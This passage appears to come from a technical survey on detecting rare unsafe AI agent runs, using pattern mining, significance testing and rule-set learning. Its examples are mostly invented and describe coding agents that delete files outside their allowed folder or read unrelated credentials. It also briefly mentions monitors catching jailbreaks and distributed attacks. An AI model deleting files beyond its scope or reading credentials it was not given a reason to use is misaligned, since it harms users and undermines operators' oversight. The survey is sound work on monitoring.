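*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses a related problem, attacks spread across several accounts, with a monitor that examines groups of users instead of single transcripts. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), because attackers reused variants of the same attack. However, its advantage narrowed as the volume of harmless traffic became very large, as it is for an operator looking for rare failures. Accidental failures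 may also be harder to group than attacks, since nobody copies a method from one run to the next.

Whether grouping similar runs puts the unsafe ones together depends on how similarity is defined. In the invented coding data, grouping by the user's request would probably scatter the ten unsafe runs, because their causes differ. Grouping by what the agent deleted, and where, would bring them together, but only an analyst who already suspected deletions would choose that grouping.

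### Choosing which runs to review

In another invented case, an operator has 100,000 runs, of which 100, or 1 in 1,000, are unsafe. A random review of 1,000 runs finds one unsafe run on average, and the chance of finding none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a filter, such as a keyword search or a judge that costs little to run, selects 2,000 runs and 20 of them are unsafe, the rate among the selected runs is 1 in 100, ten times the original rate.

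| | Random review | Review of filtered runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs found per 1,000 reviewed, on average | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of finding none in 1,000 | 37% | below 0.01% |
| Reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one | about 3,000 | about 280 |

The filter saves reviewers a great deal of work, but they never see 80 of the 100 unsafe runs. The share of unsafe runs that a filter passes to reviewers equals the share of all runs it selects times the factor by which it raises the rate of unsafe runs, here 2% × 10 = 20%. To raise the rate tenfold without missing any unsafe runs, the filter would have to select 10% of all runs.

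The 20 runs that get through are also a biased sample. If the filter selects runs with a failed deletion, every run in the sample, unsafe or normal, contains one, so a learner can't tell whether failed deletions matter. If the analyst adds ordinary runs as extra normal examples, a failed deletion looks like a perfect warning sign. In both cases, the sample contains no agent that mistyped a path and deleted the wrong folder on the first attempt. Precision measured on the filtered runs will also be too high for the full set, where unsafe runs are ten times rarer.

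Reviewers can offset some of this by reading a random sample of the rejected runs and recording each run's chance of selection. If they read 200 of the 98,000 rejected runs, each one counts as 490 runs when they estimate totals. But about 85% of the time they would find no unsafe runs in the sample, and there could still be more than 1,400 among the 98,000. A small audit can therefore show that a filter misses common failures, but it is too small to measure how many rare ones the filter misses.

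Once a first rule exists, the reviewers must choose which runs to read next. Reading the highest-scoring runs will mostly turn up more failures of kinds they already know. Runs near the alarm threshold are more useful for removing false alarms, because most of them will be normal. To find new kinds of failure, reviewers need to read runs unlike any they have seen, along with some chosen at random. With ten labels that all came from one search, most of the next round should probably go to these last two groups.

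People who have not seen the detector's output can also report new cases. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, but employees probably notice conspicuous behaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to catch. The monitor's recall on less obvious failures could therefore be much lower.

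## Mining event sequences that separate failed runs from normal ones

Once each run is recorded as a list of events and labeled as failed or normal, an analyst can search for short sequences that appear much more often in failed runs than in normal ones. This search is an old problem with good algorithms. It is harder to decide which sequences are more than coincidence when there are only a handful of failed runs.

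### When a run contains a pattern

These four runs are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Run | Events in order |
|---|---|
| A | error, permission change, delete, test |
| B | error, test, permission change, delete |
| C | test, error, delete |
| D | test, permission change, test |

A pattern such as "error → delete" is a subsequence of a run if the run contains those events in that order, even with other events between them. Runs A, B and C contain this pattern. The support of a pattern is the number of runs that contain it, or their share of all runs. Each run counts once, so a run stuck in a loop can't make a pattern look common.

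A gap limit caps the number of other events allowed between consecutive events in a pattern. The pattern "error → permission change → delete" has a support of 2, from runs A and B. With a gap limit of zero, only run A counts, because run B has a test after the error. Some limit is usually sensible, since an error at step 3 and a deletion at step 90 are probably unrelated.

A pattern is closed if every longer pattern that contains it has lower support. "Error → permission change" is not closed, because both runs that contain it go on to delete something. Keeping only closed patterns shortens the list without losing any support counts.

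### From shop customers to PrefixSpan

Agrawal and Srikant (1995), in *Mining Sequential Patterns*, posed the problem for shops that wanted to know what customers buy and in what order. In one of their examples, customers rent "Star Wars", then "Empire Strikes Back", then "Return of the Jedi", perhaps with other films in between. Agrawal and Srikant looked for every sequence above a minimum support but reported only the maximal ones, those not contained in a longer frequent sequence. This loses the counts of some shorter sequences. In the four runs above, "error → delete" has a support of 3, but a maximal list would omit it because the longer pattern with the permission change, which has a support of 2, contains it.

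The AprioriAll algorithm relies on the fact that a pattern can't have more support than any shorter pattern inside it. It counts single events, joins the frequent ones into candidate pairs, counts those, and continues one length at a time. Before each count, it drops any candidate that contains an infrequent shorter sequence. For example, it can join the frequent sequences 1-2-4 and 1-2-3 into the candidate 1-2-4-3, but it discards that candidate without counting it if 2-4-3 was not frequent.

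A year later, the same two researchers presented a more general algorithm, GSP, in *Mining Sequential Patterns: Generalizations and Performance Improvements* (Srikant and Agrawal, 1996). It introduced gap limits, which let the analyst set a minimum or maximum time between neighbouring parts of a pattern. GSP still generates candidate patterns and then counts them, which can be slow. Pei, Han and colleagues calculate in *PrefixSpan* (2001) that 1,000 frequent items produce 1,499,500 candidates of length two, including items bought together. Agent logs are easier to mine because they use a short list of event types. The longest list that Cho and colleagues used has 42 symbols, which allows only 1,764 ordered pairs but 3.1 million sequences of four events.

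Two algorithms from 2001 avoid rereading all the data for each new pattern length. Zaki's SPADE stores a list of the runs and positions where each event occurs. In the four runs above, errors occur at A1, B1 and C2, and deletions at A3, B4 and C3. Comparing these two lists is enough to show that "error → delete" has a support of 3.

PrefixSpan starts from a frequent event and searches only the events that come after it. The "prefix" in its name is the beginning of a pattern, not of a run. With a minimum support of 2, all four events in the invented runs are frequent. The table shows the patterns that begin with an error.

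| Pattern so far | What remains of each run | Events in at least two remainders |
|---|---|---|
| error | A: permission change, delete, test; B: test, permission change, delete; C: delete | permission change (2), delete (3), test (2) |
| error → permission change | A: delete, test; B: delete | delete (2) |
| error → permission change → delete | A: test | none |
| error → delete | A: test | none |
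| error → test | B: permission change, delete | none |

Each event in the last column extends the pattern, and the search stops when no event reaches the minimum. The same procedure finds that deletions and tests frequently follow a permission change, permission changes and deletions frequently follow a test, and nothing frequently follows a deletion. Twelve patterns are frequent, and eight of them are closed. The algorithm never counts a pair such as "delete → error", which occurs in none of the runs, whereas a method that generates candidates would have to count it.

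The remainder normally begins after the first occurrence of an event. With a gap limit, the program has to keep later occurrences too. In "error, test, test, error, permission change", the first error is too far from the permission change for a gap limit of one, but the second error comes immediately before it.

### When counting n-grams is enough

An n-gram is a series of n consecutive events, so counting n-grams is pattern mining with a gap limit of zero. A short script can do it. Mughal, Fatima and Bilal (2026), in *Given, When, Then, Again*, used this method to find repeated steps in software test suites. They chose it because their sequences were short, their list of symbols was finite, and exact counting was easy to get right. They counted every series of 2 to 18 consecutive steps, about 5.4 million, and found 692,020 that recurred. They used PrefixSpan only to check for series with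 a one-step gap.

The same reasoning applies to many agent logs, particularly when the suspected problem is a loop or another series of adjacent steps. N-grams work less well when the agent reads a file or lists a folder between the steps that matter, because one extra event breaks the match. The analyst can then drop routine events from the coding or allow gaps of one or two events.

Unlimited gaps are risky because they create many chances for an accidental match. A run of 30 events contains 27 four-grams, but there are 27,405 ways to pick four of its events without changing their order. The difference matters more when failed runs are longer than successful ones, as Sarro and Ye (2025) consistently found for three coding agents in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*. If failed runs have 40 events and successful ones have 22, the failed runs contain about twice as many four-grams but over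 twelve times as many four-event subsequences.

### Why a search for frequent patterns misses rare failures

In the invented coding data, 10 of 1,000 runs are unsafe because the agent deleted files outside its folder. Suppose the pattern "tool error → permission change → delete" occurs in 6 of the 10 unsafe runs and 12 of the 990 normal ones. Its support over all runs is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%, so a miner with a minimum support of 5% would discard it. The miner would also discard any pattern found only in unsafe runs, because such a pattern can't have a support above 1%. With a minimum of four runs, the miner would keep the delete pattern, along with a huge number of harmless routines.

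Contrast mining compares a pattern's support in the two classes. Here the support is 60% in unsafe runs and 1.21% in normal ones, a ratio of about 50. A routine such as "read → edit → test" might occur in all ten unsafe runs and 900 normal ones, but its ratio would be only 1.1. The search is fast because the program can mine the ten unsafe runs first and then count only the patterns it finds there in the normal runs.

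An operator can multiply the initial odds that a run is unsafe by the support ratio to get the odds once the pattern has appeared. In the invented data, the odds rise from 10:990 to about 1:2, so a third of the flagged runs (6 of 18) are unsafe.

Ratios in published agent data are often much smaller. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which turns ordinary software into test environments for agents, covers 701 successful runs and 2,280 failed ones. A language model proposed 15 behaviour patterns and judged which runs contained them. In one pattern, agents abandoned the graphical interface for command-line or other tools. This happened in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2. If only 1% of runs failed, a rule that flagged this pattern would have a precision of about 2%.

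Contrast mining can also search for events that bad runs lack. In *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow written manuals, skipped steps account for 76% of failed checks. Typically, an agent changes something without first making the lookup the manual requires. A miner that lists only what occurs in bad runs will not find a missing lookup, so the analyst must also search for patterns common in normal runs and rare in bad ones.

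### Testing a pattern with ten unsafe runs

A large ratio can come from very little evidence. A pattern that occurs in one unsafe run and no normal runs has an infinite ratio. Fisher's exact test accounts for the number of runs. For the invented pattern, the test starts from this table.

| | Pattern present | Pattern absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Normal | 12 | 978 | 990 |
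| All runs | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |

If the pattern had nothing to do with safety, the ten unsafe runs would be like ten runs drawn at random from the 1,000. On average, 0.18 of them would contain the pattern. The chance of drawing six or more is

p = Σ C(18, k) × C(982, 10 − k) ÷ C(1000, 10), summed from k = 6 to 10,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The result is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, or 3 in a billion.

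A miner tests many patterns, however. With 18 event types there are 104,976 possible sequences of four events, so 100,000 candidates is a realistic number. At the usual threshold of p = 0.05, thousands of useless patterns could pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of candidates. The resulting threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷ keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%. The invented pattern's p-value is still well below this threshold.

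Many real warning signs would not pass the significance test. The table shows the p-value of a pattern that occurs only in unsafe runs, which is the best case for a given number of runs.

| Unsafe runs with the pattern (no normal runs) | p-value | Passes with 100,000 candidates? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.01 | no |
| 2 of 10 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | no |
| 3 of 10 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | no |
| 4 of 10 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ | yes |

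So a pattern has to cover at least four of the ten unsafe runs to pass, even if it never causes a false alarm. This is a serious limitation when each run goes wrong in its own way, because a pattern that matches a mistake seen only once or twice can't pass. If the analyst had picked 30 candidates before looking at the labels, the threshold would be 0.0017, and covering two unsafe runs would be enough.

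The multiple-testing correction has to count every pattern that the search could have reported. If we kept only patterns found in at least three unsafe runs and corrected for the few hundred that remained, the threshold would be too lenient, because that filter selects the most promising patterns using the labels.

### Discarding patterns that could never pass

The statistician Robert Tarone found a valid way to shorten the list. The smallest p-value a pattern can reach depends only on how many runs contain it. A pattern found in two of the 1,000 runs can't have a p-value below 9 × 10⁻⁵, even if both runs are unsafe. Patterns that can't reach the significance threshold can't become false discoveries, so the correction doesn't need to count them.

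Suppose that the 100,000 candidates in the invented data break down as follows.

| Runs containing the pattern | Number of patterns | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 8,000 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 to 200 | 7,000 | below 10⁻⁷ |

Tarone's method finds the smallest number K such that no more than K patterns could reach a p-value of 0.05 ÷ K. If K is 7,000, the threshold is 7.1 × 10⁻⁶. The 8,000 patterns found in three runs could also reach that, which brings the total to 15,000, so K is too small. If K is 15,000, the threshold is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. The patterns found in one or two runs can't reach that, so K is large enough.

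The new p-value threshold is nearly seven times as high as the old one, so a pattern that occurs in three unsafe runs now passes even if it also occurs in one normal run (p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁶). A pattern found in only one or two runs still doesn't pass.

Very common patterns can also be excluded from the count. A pattern that occurs in 500 of the 1,000 runs, including all ten unsafe ones, has a p-value of about 0.0009.

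### What the test takes for granted

Fisher's test assumes that the runs are independent, but in the AISI test described earlier, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Suppose four of the six unsafe runs with the invented pattern were linked in this way and should count as one. The pattern would then occur in 3 of 7 unsafe runs, and the p-value would rise from 3 in a billion to about 9 in 100,000, which would fail both thresholds.

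The choice of normal runs matters just as much. Every unsafe run in the invented data contains a deletion, because the reviewers defined "unsafe" that way, so any pattern that ends in "delete" has an advantage. If only 200 of the 990 normal runs contain a deletion, comparing the unsafe runs with those 200 would be fairer. The support ratio then falls from 50 to 10, and the p-value rises to about 3 in 100,000, which is again too high to count as significant. The pattern's last event may also be the unsafe deletion itself, in which case the match comes too late for a warning.

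Even a pattern that passes may catch fewer unsafe runs than it seems to. If it catches six out of ten, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and a search that reports the best of 100,000 patterns tends to pick ones that did well in the sample by chance.

### Four-step sequences in coding agents

The closest published example of this kind of mining on agent logs is *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), but it has no significance test. Bouzenia and Pradel took 40 random runs from each of three agents that repair software, RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. About ten runs per agent were successful. They sorted the actions into eight categories, such as "explore", "generate fix" and "run tests", and left out the 8.3% of actions that fitted none. They counted sequences of four consecutive actions and compared the most frequent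 ones in successful and failed runs.

Successful RepairAgent runs alternated between proposing fixes and exploring or explaining the code, while failed runs often contained four fixes in a row. Failed OpenHands runs had more repeated searching, or repeated testing and fixing with nothing in between. Bouzenia and Pradel also labelled pairs of consecutive actions by hand. RepairAgent repeated an action unchanged in 11.3% of pairs in failed runs and 5.3% in successful ones. For AutoCodeRover, the figures were 7.3% and 0%.

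These differences are plausible, but the sample is too small to confirm most of them. Eight categories allow 4,096 four-step sequences. After a Bonferroni correction for all of them, a sequence that never occurred in an agent's ten successful runs would have to occur in at least 24 of its 30 failed runs to be statistically significant. Bouzenia and Pradel warn that their sample could be missing rare but important patterns.

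It's also unclear whether repetition causes failure. RepairAgent stops after 40 steps, and its failed runs averaged 40 steps against 22 for successful ones. An agent that has not found a fix will keep proposing fixes until it reaches the limit, so some of the repetition probably results from the task being hard. Comparing runs on the same task would help separate the effect of repetition from that of task difficulty.

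Some differences between good and bad runs do not show up in action types. Sarro and Ye found that agents identified the right file even in 72% to 81% of failed runs. If the agent then makes the wrong edit, the sequence of actions can look the same as in a successful run.

### Does order add anything beyond counts?

Sequence mining produces more candidate patterns than mining that ignores order, so it is worth using only if the order of events is informative. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) gives some evidence that it is. It codes the steps in 347 runs of one agent as planning, exploring, executing or verifying. The share of exploring steps had almost no correlation with success (−0.033), but "plan → explore → plan" was the only pattern with a significant negative effect. However, a run can contain this pattern only if it has at least two planning steps, so the number of planning steps might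 explain the result. Four event types also make 64 possible three-step patterns. Testing them all at the usual 5% level without a correction would make one or two look harmful by chance.

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) directly tested the value of order in a larger experiment. They collected 50 runs per task from each of three models on three benchmarks: τ²-bench, BFCLv3 (tasks that require several function calls) and AgentClinic (simulated medical consultations). They kept only tasks that the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and compared only runs of the same task, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the results. They used software to group similar steps into states, each combining an action with its result. They then trained a simple classifier to predict success, using about 33 runs of a task, and tested it on the rest.

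Gill and colleagues varied how much the classifier could use the order of states in a run. The first version used only which states a run visited and how often. The second added pairs of consecutive states, and the third used sequences of up to five states. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Benchmark | Single states, no order | Up to two in a row | Up to five in a row |
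|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.899 | 0.901 | 0.876 |
| BFCLv3 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| AgentClinic | 0.749 | 0.731 | 0.704 |
| Average | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.823 |

On average, pairs added nothing and longer sequences made the predictions slightly worse. In seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the version with sequences of up to five did worse than the one without order. The clear exception was GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3, where pairs raised the AUROC from 0.913 to 0.948.

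A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Gill and colleagues trained a small neural network that received the steps of a run without their positions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.906 on new τ²-bench tasks. A version that also received the positions reached only 0.814. Shuffling the steps of the test runs barely changed that version's AUROC (0.811), so it was not using the order. Gill and colleagues trained each design only once.

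Order may still matter to failure. The versions with longer sequences also included the single states, so they did worse because 33 runs were too few to learn which sequences mattered. With only one to eight labelled runs per outcome, both did worse than single states alone. An operator with ten unsafe runs faces the same difficulty. Single states can also contain some history, as when the result "this order has already been returned" reveals an earlier action. Events that record only a tool name contain less of this history, so order could matter more for them.

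All of these experiments predict task failure rather than unsafe acts, some of which depend on order by definition. For example, an agent that pays and then asks for confirmation breaks a rule that it would satisfy by asking first, although the two events are the same. Such mistakes may be uncommon, since *MANTRA* found few cases in which an agent made the right calls in the wrong order.

An analyst can check whether order matters for a pattern by counting the runs that contain the same events in any order. In the invented coding data, suppose an error, a permission change and a deletion occur together, in any order, in 6 unsafe runs and 14 normal ones. Requiring the order then removes only two false alarms, and the unordered version is the better candidate for a rule set because it has fewer variants to correct for. If the unordered version occurred in 80 normal runs instead, requiring the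 order would remove 68 false alarms.

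## Learning a short set of if-then rules

A mined sequence catches only failures that contain it. If an agent fails in several ways, an operator needs several rules, and each may need extra conditions to reduce false alarms. In the invented coding data, "tool error → permission change → delete" occurs in 6 of the 10 unsafe runs and 12 of the 990 normal ones. With the added condition "no backup before the delete", the rule matches 5 unsafe runs and 2 normal ones. A separate rule, "three identical failed calls, then a credential read", matches another 2 unsafe runs and 3 normal ones.

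| Invented rule set | Unsafe runs flagged | Normal runs flagged | Precision | Misses plus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 0 | none | 10 |
| Sequence alone | 6 | 12 | 33% | 16 |
| Backup rule (sequence AND no backup) | 5 | 2 | 71% | 7 |
| Backup rule OR credential rule | 7 | 5 | 58% | 8 |

The last line joins two rules with OR, which gives the same OR-of-AND form that Chen and colleagues use. Adding a condition to a rule can only reduce the number of runs the set flags, and adding a rule can only increase it.

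A learner that minimizes total mistakes would stop at the backup rule, because adding the credential rule removes two misses but creates three false alarms. An operator who would rather review three harmless runs than lose two sets of files would want both rules. A rule learner therefore needs an objective, which is a numerical measure of how good a rule set is, and a way to search for sets that score well.

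### Why the search is hard

Eight predicates and their negations can form 128 non-contradictory rules of one or two conditions, and those rules can form about 276 million sets of up to five. Thirty predicates, without negations, can form 4,525 rules of up to three conditions and about 15 billion sets of exactly three rules. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) note in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that finding the best small rule set is generally NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

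Scoring each rule separately and keeping the top few ignores overlap between the rules. If two rules catch the same six unsafe runs, the second adds only false alarms, while a weaker rule that catches a different run might be worth having.

### Growing and pruning one rule at a time

RIPPER, which William Cohen published in 1995, is a greedy learner, meaning that it takes the best-looking step each time and doesn't plan ahead. It splits the labelled runs at random and uses about two thirds of them to grow rules and the rest to prune them. Each rule starts empty. The program keeps adding the condition with the highest gain,

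gain = p₁ × [log₂(p₁/(p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀/(p₀ + n₀))],

where p and n are the numbers of unsafe and normal runs that the rule covers, before (0) and after (1) the addition. For the backup condition, counted over the whole invented data set, the gain is 5 × [log₂(5/7) − log₂(6/18)], or about 5.5. Growth stops when the rule covers no normal runs in the growing part.

The program then deletes conditions from the end of the rule if this raises (p − n)/(p + n) on the pruning part. It sets aside the runs that the finished rule covers and starts on the next rule. It stops adding rules when the rules and their exceptions together would take too long to write down, then checks whether revising any rule would shorten that description.

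Ten unsafe runs are too few to split well. About seven would go into the growing part and three into the pruning part, so a single run could decide whether a condition stays. The credential rule is based on two unsafe runs, and only 47% of random splits would put one of them in each part. A mistake that occurs once can appear in only one part, so the program can use it to learn a rule or to check one, but not both.

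Other greedy learners start from individual examples. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) describes a search that may find a different rule from each example, so more examples generally improve the chance of finding the best rule. With ten unsafe runs, such a search has only ten useful starting points. FIND-RS, the learner in *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (2022), takes the positive examples in turn and loosens an existing rule to cover each new one. If the looser rule would also cover a negative example, FIND-RS starts a new rule instead. If each of the ten unsafe runs has a different cause, FIND-RS could produce ten rules that each describe one run.

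### Scoring the whole set at once

The Bayesian rule sets method, which Tong Wang, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for the most probable whole set of rules given the labels, rather than judging each rule separately. A set's probability given the labels is proportional to the probability of the labels given the set times a prior that favours few, short rules. The method assumes that each flagged run has one unknown probability of being unsafe and each unflagged run has another unknown probability of being normal.

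If the analyst starts with no view about either rate, the probability of the labels is

B(TP + 1, FP + 1) × B(TN + 1, FN + 1),

where B is the beta function, TP and FP are the unsafe and normal runs that the set flags, and TN and FN are the normal and unsafe runs that it doesn't. For the invented data, this is about 815 times higher for the two-rule set than for the backup rule alone. But the prior also counts. Suppose the search allows A candidate rules of equal length, and the analyst has no preference about how many to use. Adding a second rule then multiplies the prior by 2/(A − 1). With 100 candidates, the two-rule set wins by about 16 to 1. With 5,000 candidates, the backup rule alone wins by about 3 to 1. So the same two unsafe runs justify the credential rule when the pool is small, but not when it is large.

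That caution is reasonable. If 5,000 useless rules each flagged five runs, about four of those rules would flag two unsafe runs by chance, as many as the credential rule did.

Dash, Gunluk and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, treat the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each possible rule is either in (1) or out (0). The program minimises

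missed unsafe runs + Σ (normal runs that each chosen rule flags),

while the total length of the rules must stay within a budget. A normal run that sets off two rules counts twice. Listing every possible rule would take too long, so the method begins with a few and temporarily allows fractions of a rule, which makes the problem much easier. The solution shows which runs would be most valuable to cover. The method then looks for a new rule that does well on those runs, adds it to the list and repeats, before finally going back to whole rules.

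This process can sometimes prove that no better set exists, but the proof applies only to the sample, which here has ten unsafe runs. Under this objective, where lower scores are better, the backup rule alone scores 7 in the invented data and the two-rule set scores 8, so the set proven best would leave out the credential rule.

### Editing rules where they err

Chen and colleagues point out that integer programming requires more computation as the pool of predicates and the permitted rule sets grow. Local search requires less because it starts with some rule set and makes small changes. In *Interpretable Patient Mortality Prediction with Multi-value Rule Sets* (2018), the program chooses each change by picking an example that the current set gets wrong. For a missed positive, it loosens a rule or adds one. For a false alarm, it tightens a rule or removes one. Early in the search, it sometimes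 accepts a worse set, which helps it move past sets that no single edit can improve.

FastSRS, a 2026 method by Cristina Molero-Río, Boxuan Li, Tong Wang and Cynthia Rudin, also samples errors and edits the rules around them. Chen and colleagues adapted it to agent runs with a different objective. The original minimises

(misses + false alarms)/N + C₁ × conditions + C₂ × rules + C₃ × values,

where N is the number of runs and the last term counts the values that conditions allow, such as two tools in "the tool is edit or delete". The analyst chooses the C's.

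This penalty makes it harder to keep rules that catch rare failures. Deleting a rule removes its penalty and adds at most one miss for each unsafe run the rule caught. Every rule in the best set must therefore catch at least as many unsafe runs as its penalty times the total number of runs. With 1,000 runs and a penalty of 0.003 per rule, the minimum is three unsafe runs. The credential rule catches two, so it could not be in the best set even if it raised no false alarms. The same penalty would hardly matter if half of the runs were unsafe.

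The search can also miss rules that belong in the best set. In one artificial test, small enough for a computer to check every possible rule set, FastSRS found the best set in 19 of 25 settings and returned too few rules in the other six. For an operator looking for varied failures, the missing rule might be the only one that catches a particular kind of failure.

### Remedies for imbalance and what they cost

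The most direct remedy is to count each miss as λ false alarms. In the invented data, the backup rule alone then has a weighted error of 5λ + 2 and the two-rule set has 3λ + 5, so the credential rule is worth adding when λ is above 1.5. A common choice is to give the two classes equal total weight, which here means λ = 99. But the learner would then accept a rule that caught one more unsafe run even if it added 98 false alarms, which would lower the set's precision from 58% to 7%. *Knowledge Refinement via Rule Selection* (2019) notes that the problem would be trivial if only misses counted, because the learner could select every rule. It seems better to ask reviewers how many extra false alarms they would accept to catch one more unsafe run, and set λ to that number.

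Resampling changes the data instead of the objective. Copying each unsafe run until there are 990 has the same effect on an error count as setting λ to 99, but a Bayesian learner would treat the copies as new evidence. RIPPER would probably put copies of the same run in both the growing and pruning parts, so pruning could no longer detect a rule that fits only one run. Discarding normal runs is worse for precision. If the analyst kept a random ten of the 990 normal runs, there would be an 88% chance that none of them contained the mined sequence. The bare sequence would then have perfect precision in the sample, and the learner would have no reason to add the backup condition.

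A limit on rule length stops the learner from describing single runs in detail, but if the limit is too strict, the learner can't add the condition that makes a rule usable. If the mined sequence were the only available condition, an unweighted learner would choose no rules, because the sequence alone makes 16 mistakes and the empty set makes 10. Complexity penalties are more flexible than a fixed limit, but the analyst should convert a default penalty into a number of unsafe runs, as in the FastSRS example, before accepting it. Weighting misses by λ divides that number by λ.

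Some learners instead set a standard for each rule. FIND-RS lets the analyst choose how many negative examples a rule may cover, and a higher allowance makes false alarms more likely. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022), which learns rules for when a model makes errors, drops any rule that is less than 60% accurate on a held-back tenth of the data. In the invented data, that tenth would contain one unsafe run on average. A good rule could fail the check because of one false alarm, or because the unsafe run went wrong in a way the rule doesn't cover.

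An analyst can use prior knowledge to shrink the pool of candidates. In the Bayesian calculation, cutting the pool from 5,000 to 100 changed the conclusion about the credential rule. The analyst can leave out conditions with no plausible link to harm and fix the direction of the rest, for example by allowing "no backup before the delete" but not "a backup before the delete". However, the learner then can't find a kind of failure that the analyst didn't think of.

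### How one labelled run can change the rules

Suppose the invented pool also contains a listing rule, "a deletion failed, and later the agent listed a folder outside /work/app". It catches 6 unsafe runs and flags 5 normal ones. The backup rule also catches 4 of those unsafe runs, and both earlier rules miss the other 2. No two of the three rules share a false alarm. Counting each miss as two false alarms gives the following penalties, with the lowest in bold.

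| Invented rule set | All ten unsafe runs | Without a run that only the backup rule catches | Without a run that only the credential rule catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 12 | 12 | **10** |
| Backup OR credential | **11** | 11 | 11 |
| Listing | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Listing OR credential | 12 | **10** | 12 |

Removing one run makes the learner replace the backup rule with the listing rule, and removing a different run makes it drop the credential rule. In all, three of the ten possible removals change the winning set. Changing a label from "unsafe" to "normal" could also change it, so a disagreement between two reviewers could decide which rules the operator gets.

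Label errors do much less harm in large data sets. In an artificial test with 10,000 examples and at least 2,000 in each class, FastSRS lost only about 2% in accuracy on clean test data when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Random errors largely average out when hundreds of examples support each rule, but they can't with only two.

*Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) argues that a single rule set gives only a partial picture of a learning task. Its method searches for the Rashomon set, which is all the models that perform almost as well as the best one. With only a handful of unsafe runs, reporting several such models seems more honest than reporting one winner. A reviewer would see the four rule sets in the table, and might know that agents often list outside folders for good reasons and so reject the listing rule.

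An analyst can also rerun the learner without each unsafe run in turn and see which rules it still selects. In the invented example, the backup rule is in the winning set in nine of ten reruns and the credential rule in eight. But any two reruns share eight of their nine unsafe runs, so an accidental match would also recur. Reruns can reveal that a rule depends on one run, but a rule that survives them may still be a coincidence. *SIRUS* (2019) and *MOSS* (2025) make stability a goal of the learning method. Stability alone isn't enough, since a learner that always returned an empty set of rules would be perfectly stable.

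### Rules about objects and relations

The predicates so far are yes-or-no facts about a whole prefix. They can't express that two facts concern the same object unless someone has written a predicate for that comparison in advance. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules with variables, which can express this. It takes positive examples, negative examples and a list of background facts, and searches for rules that derive the positives but not the negatives.

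*World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) applied ILP to collisions and near misses on airport runways. One learned rule is, in effect, that aircraft A and B are in danger of colliding if B is landing on runway R and A is crossing it. The rule applies to any two aircraft and any runway. A similar rule for a coding agent might flag a run if the agent read a credential for service S and the user's request had nothing to do with S. This rule could distinguish suspicious credential reads from ordinary ones without a separate predicate for every service.

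The aviation data resemble an operator's logs, with plenty of routine traffic and few incidents. A language model turned crash and incident reports into facts for the positive examples. For the negative examples, a vision-language model did the same with recorded aircraft movements drawn over airport images. The two sources didn't need to cover the same airports or dates. Experts set the vocabulary, and the evaluation used 13 predicates.

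Models make mistakes when they extract facts, so World2Rules checks consistency at four points. It rejects extractions that are still invalid after three attempts. It then pairs each incident report with one routine observation and discards the pair if the ILP program, Popper, can't find a rule that separates them. Next, it adds the surviving pairs to a collection one at a time, relearning the rules from scratch each time. If no rules fit the collection perfectly, it removes examples from the new pair until some do, or drops the pair. Finally, it deletes any rule that covers less than a fifth as many positive examples as the rule that covers the most.

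With 300 incident reports, World2Rules learned 15 rules and reached an F1 of 94.0%. Running ILP once on the extracted facts, with only the final deletion step, reached 50.8%, and GPT-4o, writing rules directly from the reports, reached 70.4%. The 43.2-percentage-point gain over single-pass ILP is good evidence that the checks help, since both versions used the same predicates and search limits. The 23.6-point gain over GPT-4o is harder to interpret because GPT-4o didn't receive the routine data.

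World2Rules caught 39 of the 44 dangerous examples in the test and raised no false alarms on the 44 safe ones. With so few safe examples, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6.6%, which is far too high where dangerous cases are rare. People also wrote out the facts by hand, so the test doesn't measure how extraction errors would affect the rules in use.

With agent logs, too, plentiful routine data can constrain the rules learned from a few incidents. Extracting facts should be easier, because tool calls already include the files, accounts and recipients involved, and an ordinary parser can read them.

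The results for small samples are less encouraging. With ten incident reports, World2Rules caught only 16 of the 44 dangerous examples (36.4%), and runway incidents probably have more in common with each other than unsafe agent runs do. Wang and colleagues could also write rules by hand, using only their fixed vocabulary, that classified every test example correctly, but an operator can't assume that a short vocabulary will cover every way an agent might do harm.

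Two of the checks would also need to change. Requiring rules to fit the data perfectly makes sense when the misfits come from extraction errors, but in agent logs a correctly recorded normal run can look much like an unsafe one. In the invented data, both the backup rule and the credential rule flag some normal runs, so World2Rules would have to find further conditions or discard some examples. The other check, the final deletion step, removes rules for uncommon incidents. If the broadest rule covered 100 reports, a correct rule for a failure seen in 15 would be deleted.

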